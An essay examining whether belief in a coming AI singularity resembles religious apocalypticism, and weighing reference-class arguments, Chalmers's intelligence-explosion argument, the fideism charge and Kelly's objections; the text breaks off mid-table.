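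People whose beliefs are compared to religion often reply that the comparison changes the subject. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "geek religion" on these grounds in 2007, and a similar dispute arose in October 2026 over the psychologist Steven Pinker. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) accused Pinker of writing dishonourably about people who fear AI. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following among rationalists, had earlier accused him of personal attacks. Pinker denied this and said he had mostly offered reasonable arguments that AI might not be so dangerous. Both men agreed that arguments about AI should be answered on the subject of AI. A critic who accepts this standard can still ask why so many people find the arguments attractive, as long as the critic doesn't present the answer as a refutation.

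### A takeoff without heaven

It remains unclear how much of the comparison with religion applies to the claim that matters most in the current dispute, which is that AI systems will soon do the work of AI researchers and that superintelligence will follow within two years. A forecaster can make this claim without mentioning uploading or immortality, or saying whether the result will be good.

Her forecast does not require three of Geraci's five elements. The first is dualism. She assumes that a computer can do what brains do, but she need not think that minds are noble and bodies contemptible, or that good and evil are at war. She also need not feel alienated from the present world, and may like it very much. Finally, nobody in her forecast gets a new body.

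The world that a singularity forecaster predicts only partly resembles the new world of religious apocalypse. It will be very different from ours, perhaps beyond recognition, but nothing in the forecast makes it pure or just. Geraci calls disaster films "eschatological" and not truly apocalyptic, because they show the end of the old world without the better one that resolves the believer's suffering. By that test, a forecaster who adds that the machines will probably kill everyone is closer to religion in predicting the end, but is still not apocalyptic. Some pessimists do fit Geraci's definition, because they expect a paradise if humanity gets through the danger. SSRC's *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay by Ruby Thelot, compares the fear of superintelligence with the war of Gog and Magog, which in Jewish thought is the final trial before the messiah comes. That comparison applies only to people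 who expect something wonderful after the trial.

An advocate who leaves out uploading still treats the outcome as guaranteed if she calls it inevitable, as Vinge did when he wrote that the singularity will happen if it can, but not if she gives a probability and names findings that would lower it. Good's 1965 argument, which also leaves out uploading, falls between these positions, since he thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once somebody had built the first ultraintelligent machine.

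Two features that are not on the list of five also appear throughout the ancient texts. The first is the nearness of the end. Ezra's angel tells him that "the age is hurrying swiftly to its end," and our forecaster also thinks there is little time. The second is a power greater than human. A superintelligence would count as a superhuman being on a generous reading of Tylor, but Spiro's definition of religion also requires worship or other customary dealings with it.

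The remaining similarity is that both predict a drastic change, coming soon, through something more powerful than we are. Many secular warnings share these features. In 1939, for example, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible in the immediate future and could lead to extremely powerful bombs of a new type.

Advocates seldom make only the bare claim. Kurzweil makes the full set of claims, and Maréchal quotes Musk as wanting to preserve "the light of consciousness". Clark's lecture to the International Monetary Fund was mostly about mathematics, code and the speed of research. Lorrimar, a theologian who also wrote for the 2019 symposium, judged that even scenarios that include uploading "differ markedly in content" from traditional religious ones, though they belong to the same apocalyptic category.

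## What a likeness to religion shows about whether a forecast is true

Critics often treat the resemblance to religion as a reason to think that the singularity will not happen. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued this way in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He imagined strangers in funny robes who knock on your door and tell you that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. You question them for an hour and can't fault their argument. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and your experience suggests that they are a cult, so you still have good reason to distrust them. Cegłowski thought belief in superintelligence called for the same wariness. He called it "Religion 2.0", in which committed atheists build their god instead of believing in one from the start.

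Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk compares belief in AI risk to religion, but it also makes eleven arguments about the substance, such as the difficulty of defining intelligence, that don't depend on the comparison. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) revived the talk in June and repeated his line that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment", but left out the end of his sentence, "given our current technology". His claim was reasonable in 2016, but the omitted qualifier matters because researchers now run experiments on how well AI does AI research.

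People argue in two ways that a forecast is probably false because it resembles a religion. Some attribute belief in the forecast to a wish or a fear, and others count how often similar beliefs have come true.

### Beliefs that come from wishes

Cegłowski found four possible routes to immortality in the idea of superintelligence. Machines might keep our bodies young, scan our brains into computers, or rebuild the dead from other people's memories. And if we already live in a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups of us. A wish not to die could make these ideas attractive, but it can't explain why other people expect the machines to kill everyone. Critics attribute that expectation to fear.

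Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The stock example is the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but experiments have since confirmed the ring, so the dream no longer matters. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky repeats another classic example: "Flight is a religious idea, so the Wright Brothers must be liars".

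*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) explains when a belief's origin bears on whether it is true. If someone believes that the cat is on the mat because they see it there in daylight, the belief's origin is an excellent reason to think it true, since eyesight in good light is reliable. To show from its origin that a belief is probably *false*, a critic must show that it came from a process that is wrong more often than right. Klement calls such processes "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. One of his examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything his parents believe. Wishful thinking is merely unreliable, like a magic eight-ball that answers yes-or-no questions at random, so learning that a belief came from a wish removes a reason to hold it but doesn't give a reason to believe the opposite.

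A detailed prediction made without evidence is likely to be false. Klement gives the example of an astrologer who predicts a person's life in great detail and will almost certainly be wrong, because there are so many details to get wrong. If a wish were the only source of the claim that machines will one day outthink us, the claim would lack support, but Kurzweil's full sequence, with uploading, resurrection by simulation and immortality by 2045, would be very improbable if it had the same source.

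The general test is whether people would hold the belief whether or not it were true. What their believing tells us depends on this ratio:

P(people believe it, if it is true) ÷ P(people believe it, if it is false)

People's belief in a forecast is evidence against it only if they would be less likely to believe it if it were true than if it were false. If they would be equally likely to believe it either way, their belief is no evidence. A post on the economics blog Econlib (2011) argued that flying saucers having many embarrassing believers is no evidence against aliens, unless real aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. A reader replied that the cultists are still a reason to doubt reported sightings, because the witnesses are probably cultists. Both points are right. Excitement about AI can't make superintelligence less likely, but we should give less weight to an excited person's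 claim that it is coming.

Some advocates rely heavily on the testimony of the people who build AI, arguing that these people understand it best and expect a singularity. Klement describes a family of similar arguments, in which someone infers that a belief is true because its truth best explains why people hold it. One of his examples is that if whole Christian communities believed that the scriptures described a real life, perhaps the best explanation is that somebody lived it. A critic can fairly answer that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief better. This doesn't prove Christianity false, but it may defeat that argument for it. In the same way, the comparison with religion is a fair answer to an argument from insiders' confidence, but not to evidence from measurements.

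The critic also has to show that the insiders would be confident regardless of the facts, which is easier for some insiders than for others. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when no machine came close to doing what he predicted, so his confidence can't have come from watching capable AI at work. An engineer who ignored the subject until AI began writing most of her code formed her view after seeing what AI could do. Skeptics have motives too, since they may hope that their skills will keep their value or fear looking gullible to colleagues. If we discount the testimony of both sides for these reasons, we have to judge how probable the forecast is from the remaining evidence.

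### Beliefs that have always failed

The statistical version of the argument does not depend on motives. It takes the outside view, which means estimating from how similar past cases turned out rather than from the details of the present one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how the idea began in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). While working with a team on a new school curriculum, he asked an expert in the group how similar teams had done. About 40 percent had failed, and the expert rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Kahneman says that the right conclusion was clear and that he "idiotically" did not act on it. He adds that the reference class, or set of comparable cases, was pretty obvious because the other teams had also been writing curricula.

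In 2010 a LessWrong user called taw judged the singularity by the track record of similar beliefs. Taw wrote that beliefs in the coming of a new world, whether good or evil, form a huge class with a consistent success rate of 0%, and that beliefs in almost omnipotent beings had done no better. Taw therefore gave the singularity a very low probability and challenged readers to name any class of past cases that made it look likely.

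Readers offered agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, which both produced a world that earlier people would hardly have recognized. These examples show that new worlds do arrive, but taw was counting *beliefs*, and as far as anyone knows, no hunter-gatherer predicted farming. History may contain several great transformations even if the people who announce the next one are nearly always wrong. One reader replied that many early industrialists understood that an old order was ending. If so, taw's figure of zero was too low, though it is hard to say by how much, since nobody had compiled the list of beliefs that taw was summarizing.

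Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers a more careful version of the argument, restricted to popular fears that technology will destroy civilization. These began after the First World War with a general dread of new weapons, followed by fears of nuclear explosions, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource exhaustion, pollution, global warming and, most recently, AI. The article leaves out Christian millenarian movements because their followers expected Christ to bring about a permanent utopia. It also concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which we should judge separately from the trend.

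Civilization has survived all eight of the earlier fears, but not all of them were clearly mistaken. Three concern what would follow a large nuclear war, and no such war has taken place. Global warming is still going on. Pollution eased after wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s, so the warnings may have helped prevent what they predicted. In the 1930s Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. He was partly right, since bombers did destroy cities, but civilization survived. Any record of past predictions of human extinction can contain only failures, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

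People also tend to cite the failed forecasts they remember. In *The Doomers Were Right*, the blogger algon33 sets out the popular argument that the path of innovation is "lined with skulls of would be doomsayers", who warned that books would ruin memory and that machines would put textile workers out of work. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. But machines did put many handloom weavers out of work. We can use a list of false alarms to estimate how often alarms are false only if its author also looked for true ones.

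### Reference class tennis

Even if every list were perfect, a forecaster would still have to choose which one to use. *By what metric do you judge a reference class* gives the example of a friend called Josh, who is male, likes jazz, was born in Germany and has a freckle on his toe. Each of these facts puts him in a different class, and the classes may give different predictions about him. Shortly before making his argument about the singularity, taw acknowledged in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* that choosing the proper class is not straightforward and can be disputed.

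The economist Robin Hanson chose a very different class from taw's. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he treats history as a series of long periods of steady growth with sudden jumps between them. While people lived by hunting and gathering, their numbers doubled about every 250,000 years. After the invention of farming, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, roughly 250 times as fast. After the Industrial Revolution the world economy came to double about every 15 years, which is 60 times as fast again. If a third jump resembled these two, the economy would soon double in somewhere between three weeks and three months. (Hanson writes "from a week to a month", which is faster than his own figures imply.)

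Hanson also looked for hints about timing. The hunting economy doubled nine times before it gave way, the farming economy seven times, and the industrial economy had already doubled ten times when he wrote in 2008. On that pattern, the next jump was overdue. When he instead used the sixteen doublings in the earlier growth of animal brains as his guide, he got a date around 2075. He warned that we would be fools to confidently expect all these patterns to continue, but he also thought it foolish to ignore them. His reference class contains only two well-documented jumps, and the figures don't show that the next one must come from AI. He argued for AI separately, on the grounds that human labour is the one scarce input that affects the whole economy.

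Hanson reached a different result from another outside view. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he judged human-level AI to be at least a century away, partly because enthusiasm for AI looked to him like earlier booms that had faded. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, since an economy can be due for a jump while the cause of the jump is still distant. But someone who wanted an early or a late date could find support for either in his work.

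Yudkowsky called this sort of exchange "reference class tennis". He said that if he had to play, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, because all three change the process that produces complicated things. He would then conclude that anyone who expects business as usual will look pathetically overcautious. His point was that every player can explain the result afterwards. They can liken AI to the origin of life if it takes off in one laboratory, to farming if the whole economy speeds up, and to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel if nothing happens.

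Yudkowsky did accept the outside view for some forecasts. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before. When asked when they usually finished such work, they said one day before. Past experience is an excellent guide here because each new essay is much like the earlier ones. Yudkowsky would trust the outside view only when the new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from one another. Otherwise, he says, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy.

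The condition makes sense because we group cases into a reference class by features we can see, hoping they also share the hidden causes that determine how they turn out. The forecasts in 4 Ezra and in Hal Lindsey's books were made nearly nineteen centuries apart, yet both took their timetable from sacred revelation and relied on God to carry it out. A forecast of rapid takeoff may share their urgency, but it has a different source and mechanism, and in those respects it is further from them than they are from each other. So taw's class fails the test. Yudkowsky's own class fails it even more badly, because its two members have little in common, and Hanson's two jumps are hardly products of the same process either.

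*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* discusses multicalibration, a method from research on algorithmic fairness that avoids the need to choose one reference class. It makes a model's predictions match the observed frequencies in many overlapping classes at once. This is useful for a hospital or a bank with thousands of past cases, but there have been no past AI takeoffs to calibrate against.

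Yudkowsky instead proposed looking at causes and drawing only rough conclusions from them. In *The Weak Inside View*, he again objected to extending Moore's law past superhuman AI. He argued that much faster minds ought to speed up progress, but wouldn't say by how much. A commenter reasonably replied that computers already did more and more of the work of designing chips, yet the doubling time had not shortened, because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. Yudkowsky's argument seems overwhelming if the problems stay equally hard, but much weaker if they get harder. He also admitted that he could hardly think of a historical case in which this style of reasoning had competed with extrapolation. Hanson wanted a proper record of which style had done better, which is itself a request for an outside view.

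Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later proposed that people drop the term "outside view". He had once urged his colleagues to use the method far more, but he noticed that they now applied the name to extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and even feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Psychologists had shown that reference classes work well in certain conditions, and the shared name gave untested methods the same credibility. He asked people to name the method they were actually using. Cegłowski, for example, calls his reaction to the visitors in robes the outside view, but he counts no past cases. He relies on the feeling that the visitors are weird, which may be sensible but doesn't deserve the trust given to a statistic. Some readers thought Kokotajlo's proposal too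 drastic and suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view".

### From a record of failure to a probability

A record with no successes does not imply a probability of zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of success next time from *s* successes in *n* past cases:

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that we start with no idea of the success rate and that the cases are interchangeable, like Yudkowsky's balls in a barrel. Suppose we find 98 prophecies of a new world, all of them false. The chance that the next one is true is then 1/100. If we use only the eight fears in Palladium's history, and generously count them all as failures, the chance is 1/10. The second starting probability is ten times the first, even though neither class contains a success.

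Suppose we find evidence that we would expect to see 60 percent of the time in a world heading for rapid takeoff and 3 percent of the time in a world that is not. The evidence is 20 times more likely if the forecast is true than if it is false, so by Bayes' rule we multiply the odds by 20. A starting probability of 1/100 means odds of 1 to 99, which become 20 to 99, a probability of 20/(20 + 99), or about 17 percent. A starting probability of 1/10 means odds of 1 to 9, which become 20 to 9, or about 69 percent.

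| Past cases, all failures | Starting probability | After evidence with a factor of 20 | Factor needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 69% | 9 |
| 98 | 1% | 17% | 99 |
| 998 | 0.1% | 2% | 999 |

Two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the forecast is more likely true than false, simply because they chose different reference classes. Adding more sects to the list doesn't settle the matter. If fifty sects relied on the same prophecy in Daniel, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. Laplace's rule treats them as independent, so it will overstate what we learn from them.

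More evidence shrinks the disagreement. A second, independent result with a factor of 20 would raise the 17 percent to 80 and the 69 percent to 98. A result 20 times more likely if the forecast is false than if it is true would instead cut the original 10 percent to about half a percent. Someone who began at exactly zero would never move, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

The result then depends on which evidence deserves a large factor. Crowded conferences, huge investments and chief executives' announcements that the singularity has begun deserve very little weight, because an ordinary technology boom would produce them too. Good measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research might deserve much more. The likeness to religion should enter the calculation only once. A critic who has already used it to class the forecast with failed prophecies can't lower the forecast's probability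 again because it sounds like a prophecy.

### What the likeness justifies

A forecast's likeness to religion is a good reason to check it for motivated reasoning, especially where it promises what the forecaster wants. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, expects immortality by 2045, when he would be 97. His personal stake doesn't make the date wrong, but it is a reason to check the steps leading to it more carefully than those behind a claim about next year's computer chips. Proudfoot complains that futurists simply assume future AIs will want to save everybody, and that assumption deserves the same scrutiny. So do pessimists' arguments, where dread could make a weak premise seem solid.

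How far to trust outward signs depends on whether the listener can check the argument. In its 2017 reply to Cegłowski, MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, agreed that we should lower our confidence when an idea looks cranky. But it held that once we have heard the argument, the speaker's appearance is nearly irrelevant. It noted that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that we tell them apart by their arguments and results. This is right for a listener who can tell a good argument from a bad one, but Cegłowski had explained why he doubted that he could. As a young man he used to listen to conspiracy theorists on the radio while driving home at night, and would pull over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. For someone that persuadable, a brilliant argument is weak evidence, and outward signs remain informative. Results that other people can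 repeat would help him more than further discussion.

The history of failed prophecies is also relevant to how believers should act. MIRI observed that most millenarians were wrong and harmed themselves by acting on their beliefs, for example by making short-sighted financial decisions. Someone who gives rapid takeoff a 69 percent probability still has reason to save for retirement, because that leaves a 31 percent probability that it won't happen.

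Yudkowsky proposed that people who lose faith in a source should doubt everything they learned from it, without assuming that the opposite is true, and should be extremely suspicious if its early suggestions all still seem right. He gave up his own youthful certainty that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, but kept his belief from the same years that an intelligence explosion was coming. By his rule, that belief needs support that does not depend on the enthusiasm he had when he adopted it.

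## Whether belief in the singularity rests on faith or on evidence

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to give the intelligence explosion that kind of independent support. He thought academics had neglected the idea, perhaps because it sounded speculative, and had left it to internet forums and popular books. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, therefore restated Good's argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Two years later, three researchers examined those premises and concluded that belief in the singularity rests on faith.

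### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
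4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would reduce the conclusion to the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect nothing dramatic before 2200, so even if the argument is sound, it does not establish that a rapid takeoff will happen in our lifetimes.

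Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would be intelligent. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build something that uses the same processes, since the argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer. Searle objects that a perfect imitation might still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by judging intelligence purely on behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

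Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that our existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Even if it evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, we would still find ourselves on one of them, because the others have no observers. Chalmers answered their commentary and 25 others in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), where he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

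Chalmers's second premise depends on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation isn't clearly extendible either, because past a certain point, improving a simulation makes it more accurate but not more intelligent. Brain simulation therefore gives little support to the second premise, although it is the technique that best supports the first, and Chalmers needs another way to get beyond the human level. He thought machine learning would be extendible, and today's large language models did come from machine learning.

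The third premise is Good's loop. Suppose a human team builds a machine that is more intelligent than the team by some amount δ. If that machine can build another that is better by at least δ, and every later machine can do the same, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. The argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

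Much depends on this thesis. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then to 2.5, the series levels off about 21 percent above its starting point. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains would reach a limit like this. Chalmers replied that he had defined every step as at least δ, so the gains can't shrink below that. That is correct, but it leaves open whether anyone can keep taking steps of that size. His evidence that they can is mostly a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He says the two differed fairly little in ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This is a nice example, but only one, and later critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad have concentrated on this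 assumption about growth.

Chalmers has another version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. It requires an ability that machines can use to improve that same ability, such as programming, and a link between it and other abilities we care about, such as doing science. That link could fail if machines got better at programming without getting much better at making peace. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, because people or the machines themselves might decide not to build the next generation. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 above one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

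### The charge of fideism

Fideism means holding a belief on faith, without adequate support from reasoning or observation. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) argued that everyone who expects a singularity within a century believes in it this way. They begin with a class of events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if rational people would change their beliefs and behaviour if they learned it was coming. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody has observed, and temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. Their standard examples are Christian miracle claims such as the Resurrection. They think a claim about the singularity has the same structure, and that we can ask the same question about the grounds for it, though they don't think the singularity is supernatural.

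To grade those grounds, they borrow a nine-point scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The middle and upper levels are:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1, or "I exist" |
| Evident | There is a coffee cup in front of me |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A murder charge that deserves a conviction |
| Probable | A murder charge that is likely true but not proved well enough to convict |
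| Counterbalanced | A claim that a rational person would bet neither for nor against |

Four negative levels mirror the positive ones, down to "certainly false".

In their scheme, a rationalist believes in such an event only on the basis of a valid deductive argument whose premises are all at least probable. An empiricist requires direct sense perception of the event, perhaps with some deduction added. A fideist believes even though every available argument has at least one premise that is counterbalanced (as likely to be false as true) or worse. They treat an argument as only as strong as its weakest premise, so two excellent premises can't make up for a third that is counterbalanced.

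They then test Chalmers's premises against the scale, starting at the top. They say the first premise is not certain, because its denial is consistent. It is logically possible that human minds process information in ways that exceed any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If they do, and neither AI nor the process of building it can exceed that limit, AI will never reach the human level. They say the premise is not beyond reasonable doubt either, because nobody has shown to that standard that this view of the mind is wrong. Nor do they consider it evident, because people in 2012 could see that "a sharp toddler" was far better at conversation than any machine, and that no machine could write the simple programs set for beginners.

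On the remaining word, "probable", they point out that work on formal reasoning goes back over two thousand years to Aristotle and had still not produced a machine that could program as well as a mediocre novice. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument". They also argue that anyone who says machines will probably surpass human intelligence should be able to say which functions the better machine could compute that we can't. They found no such account in the advocates' writings.

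"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" states that its argument doesn't show that the singularity won't happen, and that its believers are fideists even if it does happen. This is a useful distinction, and a more careful one than most critics draw, but the paper's scheme has trouble with degrees of belief. Consider someone who thinks that two of the premises are nearly certain and that the third has an even chance of being true. If she is sure that superintelligence is coming, she has gone beyond her evidence. If she gives it a probability of a little under one half, she believes exactly as much as her premises support, and her belief involves no faith. The rule that a conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise can also be too generous. Three independent premises with a probability of 0.7 each all count as "probable", but the chance that all three are true is only about 0.34.

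### The replies of Vinge and Anissimov

In one of two short responses printed after the chapter, Vinge agreed that pure deduction is useless here, as he thought it was for almost everything outside mathematics. Science ideally combines reasoning with experiments designed to disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible. People who discuss future technology can rarely do this, so he recommended that they consider several scenarios, decide which symptoms and benchmarks would point to each, and watch for them. He thought it was fine that some participants may believe more than they can justify, because without a little faith among entrepreneurs we would have fewer failures but also fewer wonderful inventions.

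Scenario planning is a sensible answer to the charge that belief in the singularity rests on faith, provided that people name the symptoms of each scenario in advance and accept those that count against their own view. Vinge did this in 1993, when he described what a failed forecast would look like. His defence of faith applies more narrowly. An entrepreneur's confidence may help a company succeed, but a forecaster's confidence can't help a forecast come true unless the forecaster is also building the machines, as Altman and Clark are.

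Vinge also had an answer to the demand, made by Bringsjord and his co-authors, for an account of superhuman intelligence. His example was running a program much faster once it could pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. He called this "weak superhumanity" and expected true superhumanity to involve far more. Bringsjord and his co-authors dismiss speed as uninteresting, because a fast computer running a trivial program is still doing something trivial. But even if they are right about speed, their demand is too strict. We can be confident that Einstein was more intelligent than a mouse, even though nobody can list the functions that he could compute and the mouse couldn't.

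The futurist writer Michael Anissimov focused on the suggestion that minds exceed Turing machines. He said that decades of cognitive science and a preference for simpler explanations favour the view that the brain is an enormous parallel computer. He suspected that people who deny this start from an intuition that humans are special and look for arguments afterwards. He is right that the first part of the chapter's case depends on the possibility of minds that exceed Turing machines, and that few researchers believe in them. But his remark about motives no more refutes his opponents than critics refute belief in the singularity by attributing it to a fear of death. He also doesn't address the toddler or the beginner's programs, which don't depend on unusual theories of mind.

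Chalmers answered a similar argument, made by Bringsjord in a companion paper, more thoroughly. He replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be ordinary computers in the mathematical sense, and that the same class could include minds much more intelligent than Einstein's. If brains do exceed Turing machines, they presumably do so through some natural process that engineers could also use. So even if Bringsjord were right about human minds, it would not follow that machines can't match them.

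### The critics' tests in late 2026

The charge of fideism rested partly on what machines could not do in 2012, and we can now recheck that part. To pass the program-writing test, a machine must take the mathematical description of any function from whole numbers to whole numbers and produce a program that computes it. No machine could pass the test as literally stated, because some functions cannot be computed. Turing proved that no program computes the function that gives 1 if the *n*th computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. The authors clearly had easier cases in mind, because they complained that machines failed even on functions from introductory classes. Current AI models write programs for those functions in seconds and handle far harder ones. Vinge suspected in 2012 that the milestone was already within reach.

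The cognitive scientists Plebe and Perconti set a more demanding test in the same book. In *The Slowdown Hypothesis* (2012), they wrote that no artificial system could design new algorithms, an ability they called the aspect of intelligence most crucial to the singularity. Ten years later, DeepMind's AlphaTensor found ways to multiply matrices of certain sizes with fewer multiplications than any known method.

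*Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, reports that in a five-minute Turing test in 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quotes the comment's conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. Chalmers is a little more reserved. In the interview *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?* (Hayes and Chalmers, 2026), he pointed out that the judges were random people from the internet and said that an expert with two hours would still notice differences. But the first premise of his argument for the singularity requires only AI as intelligent as an average human, measured by behaviour. That premise used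 to be a forecast about coming centuries and is now a dispute about how to describe existing products.

This reversal counts for more because two of the authors, Bringsjord and Bringsjord, wrote in a 2011 abstract for the chapter that facts like the toddler's superiority count "not in favor of S, but against it". S is the claim that the singularity will come within about a century. If the failures of machines were evidence against S, their later success has to be evidence for it. However, it is mainly evidence for the first premise. A machine that can write a student's program, or even most of a company's code, may be unable to design a better successor. Experiments that set AI to work on real research problems give better evidence of whether it can.

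Altman and Clark say that the singularity has begun, so for them it is no longer far off in time either. Riemer and Peter (2026) disagree with Altman in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Whoever is right, a claim about what is happening now can be checked by ordinary means, unlike a claim about the next hundred years.

### Kelly's five assumptions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a similar charge in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), five years after the fideism chapter. The title refers to Pacific islanders who, after the Second World War, prayed for aircraft to return with more goods. Kelly identified five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI: that AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate, that it will become general-purpose like us, that we can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence can expand without limit, and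 that superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He found no evidence for any of them and concluded that the expectation of superhuman AI was closer to religion than to science. Some of the five assumptions have since held up much better than others.

Kelly wrote that there was "zero evidence" of exponential improvement in AI, which he defined as doubling in power at regular intervals. He had asked Kurzweil about it, who replied that AI advances level by level, with each new level taking exponentially more effort. Kelly reasonably took this to mean that effort, rather than results, was growing exponentially. In 2025 the testing organization METR published a measurement of the kind Kelly wanted. It estimated that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That satisfies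 Kelly's definition if task length is a fair measure of power. But Chalmers warned that almost any measure of intelligence on which growth looks explosive can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that it doesn't, and METR's doublings do form a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Kelly's argument against general-purpose machines has become less convincing. He claimed that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. But Chen and colleagues point to large language models that have earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, worked with mathematicians on new theorems and written literary texts that readers preferred to those of human experts. Kelly also predicted that no single system would do everything better than we do. That is still true, but takeoff doesn't require such a system. In the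 version of Chalmers's argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence, it is enough for one ability to improve itself and raise others with it.

In theory any computer can imitate any other, but only with unlimited memory and time, so Kelly expected humanlike thought to need something like living tissue rather than silicon. Chatbots now hold humanlike conversations on silicon at least as fast as people do. Kelly could answer that they produce their replies in a very unhuman way, and he did predict that AI would be "alien". But an alien machine that designs better machines would still start an intelligence explosion.

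As for intelligence without limit, Kelly is surely right that nothing physical is infinite, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the upper limit. His argument also works if improvement stops after the 49 generations in the example above, or however many it takes.

The fifth objection remains serious. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the idea that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody can cure ageing by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because cells take weeks or years to respond to an experiment. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. He says the same of AI itself, since inventing a better mind takes data and trial and error as well as thought. AI's successes in mathematics don't refute this, because mathematicians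 hardly need laboratories. AI research falls between mathematics and biology. Its experiments run on computers, which are much faster than cells, but the chips are expensive and a large training run still takes months.

Kelly granted that he could be wrong and that the chance of a singularity was greater than zero. But he never gave a number, so it is hard to know how far he disagreed with someone like Chalmers.

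### Putting a number on each premise

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen proposed a simple way to find out. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divides the forecast into three events. A is human-level AI within a hundred years. B is that such machines rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than we are. C is that this transforms the world beyond recognition. Since C requires B and B requires A,

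p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Nielsen doesn't argue for particular values. He asks which values a reasonable person could hold, and thinks that any extreme figure would show overconfidence, because nobody understands intelligence well enough to justify it. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100 percent certain of spelling a word correctly got it right only 80 percent of the time. His limits work out as follows:

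| Position | p(A) | p(B given A) | p(C given B) | p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme skeptic | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
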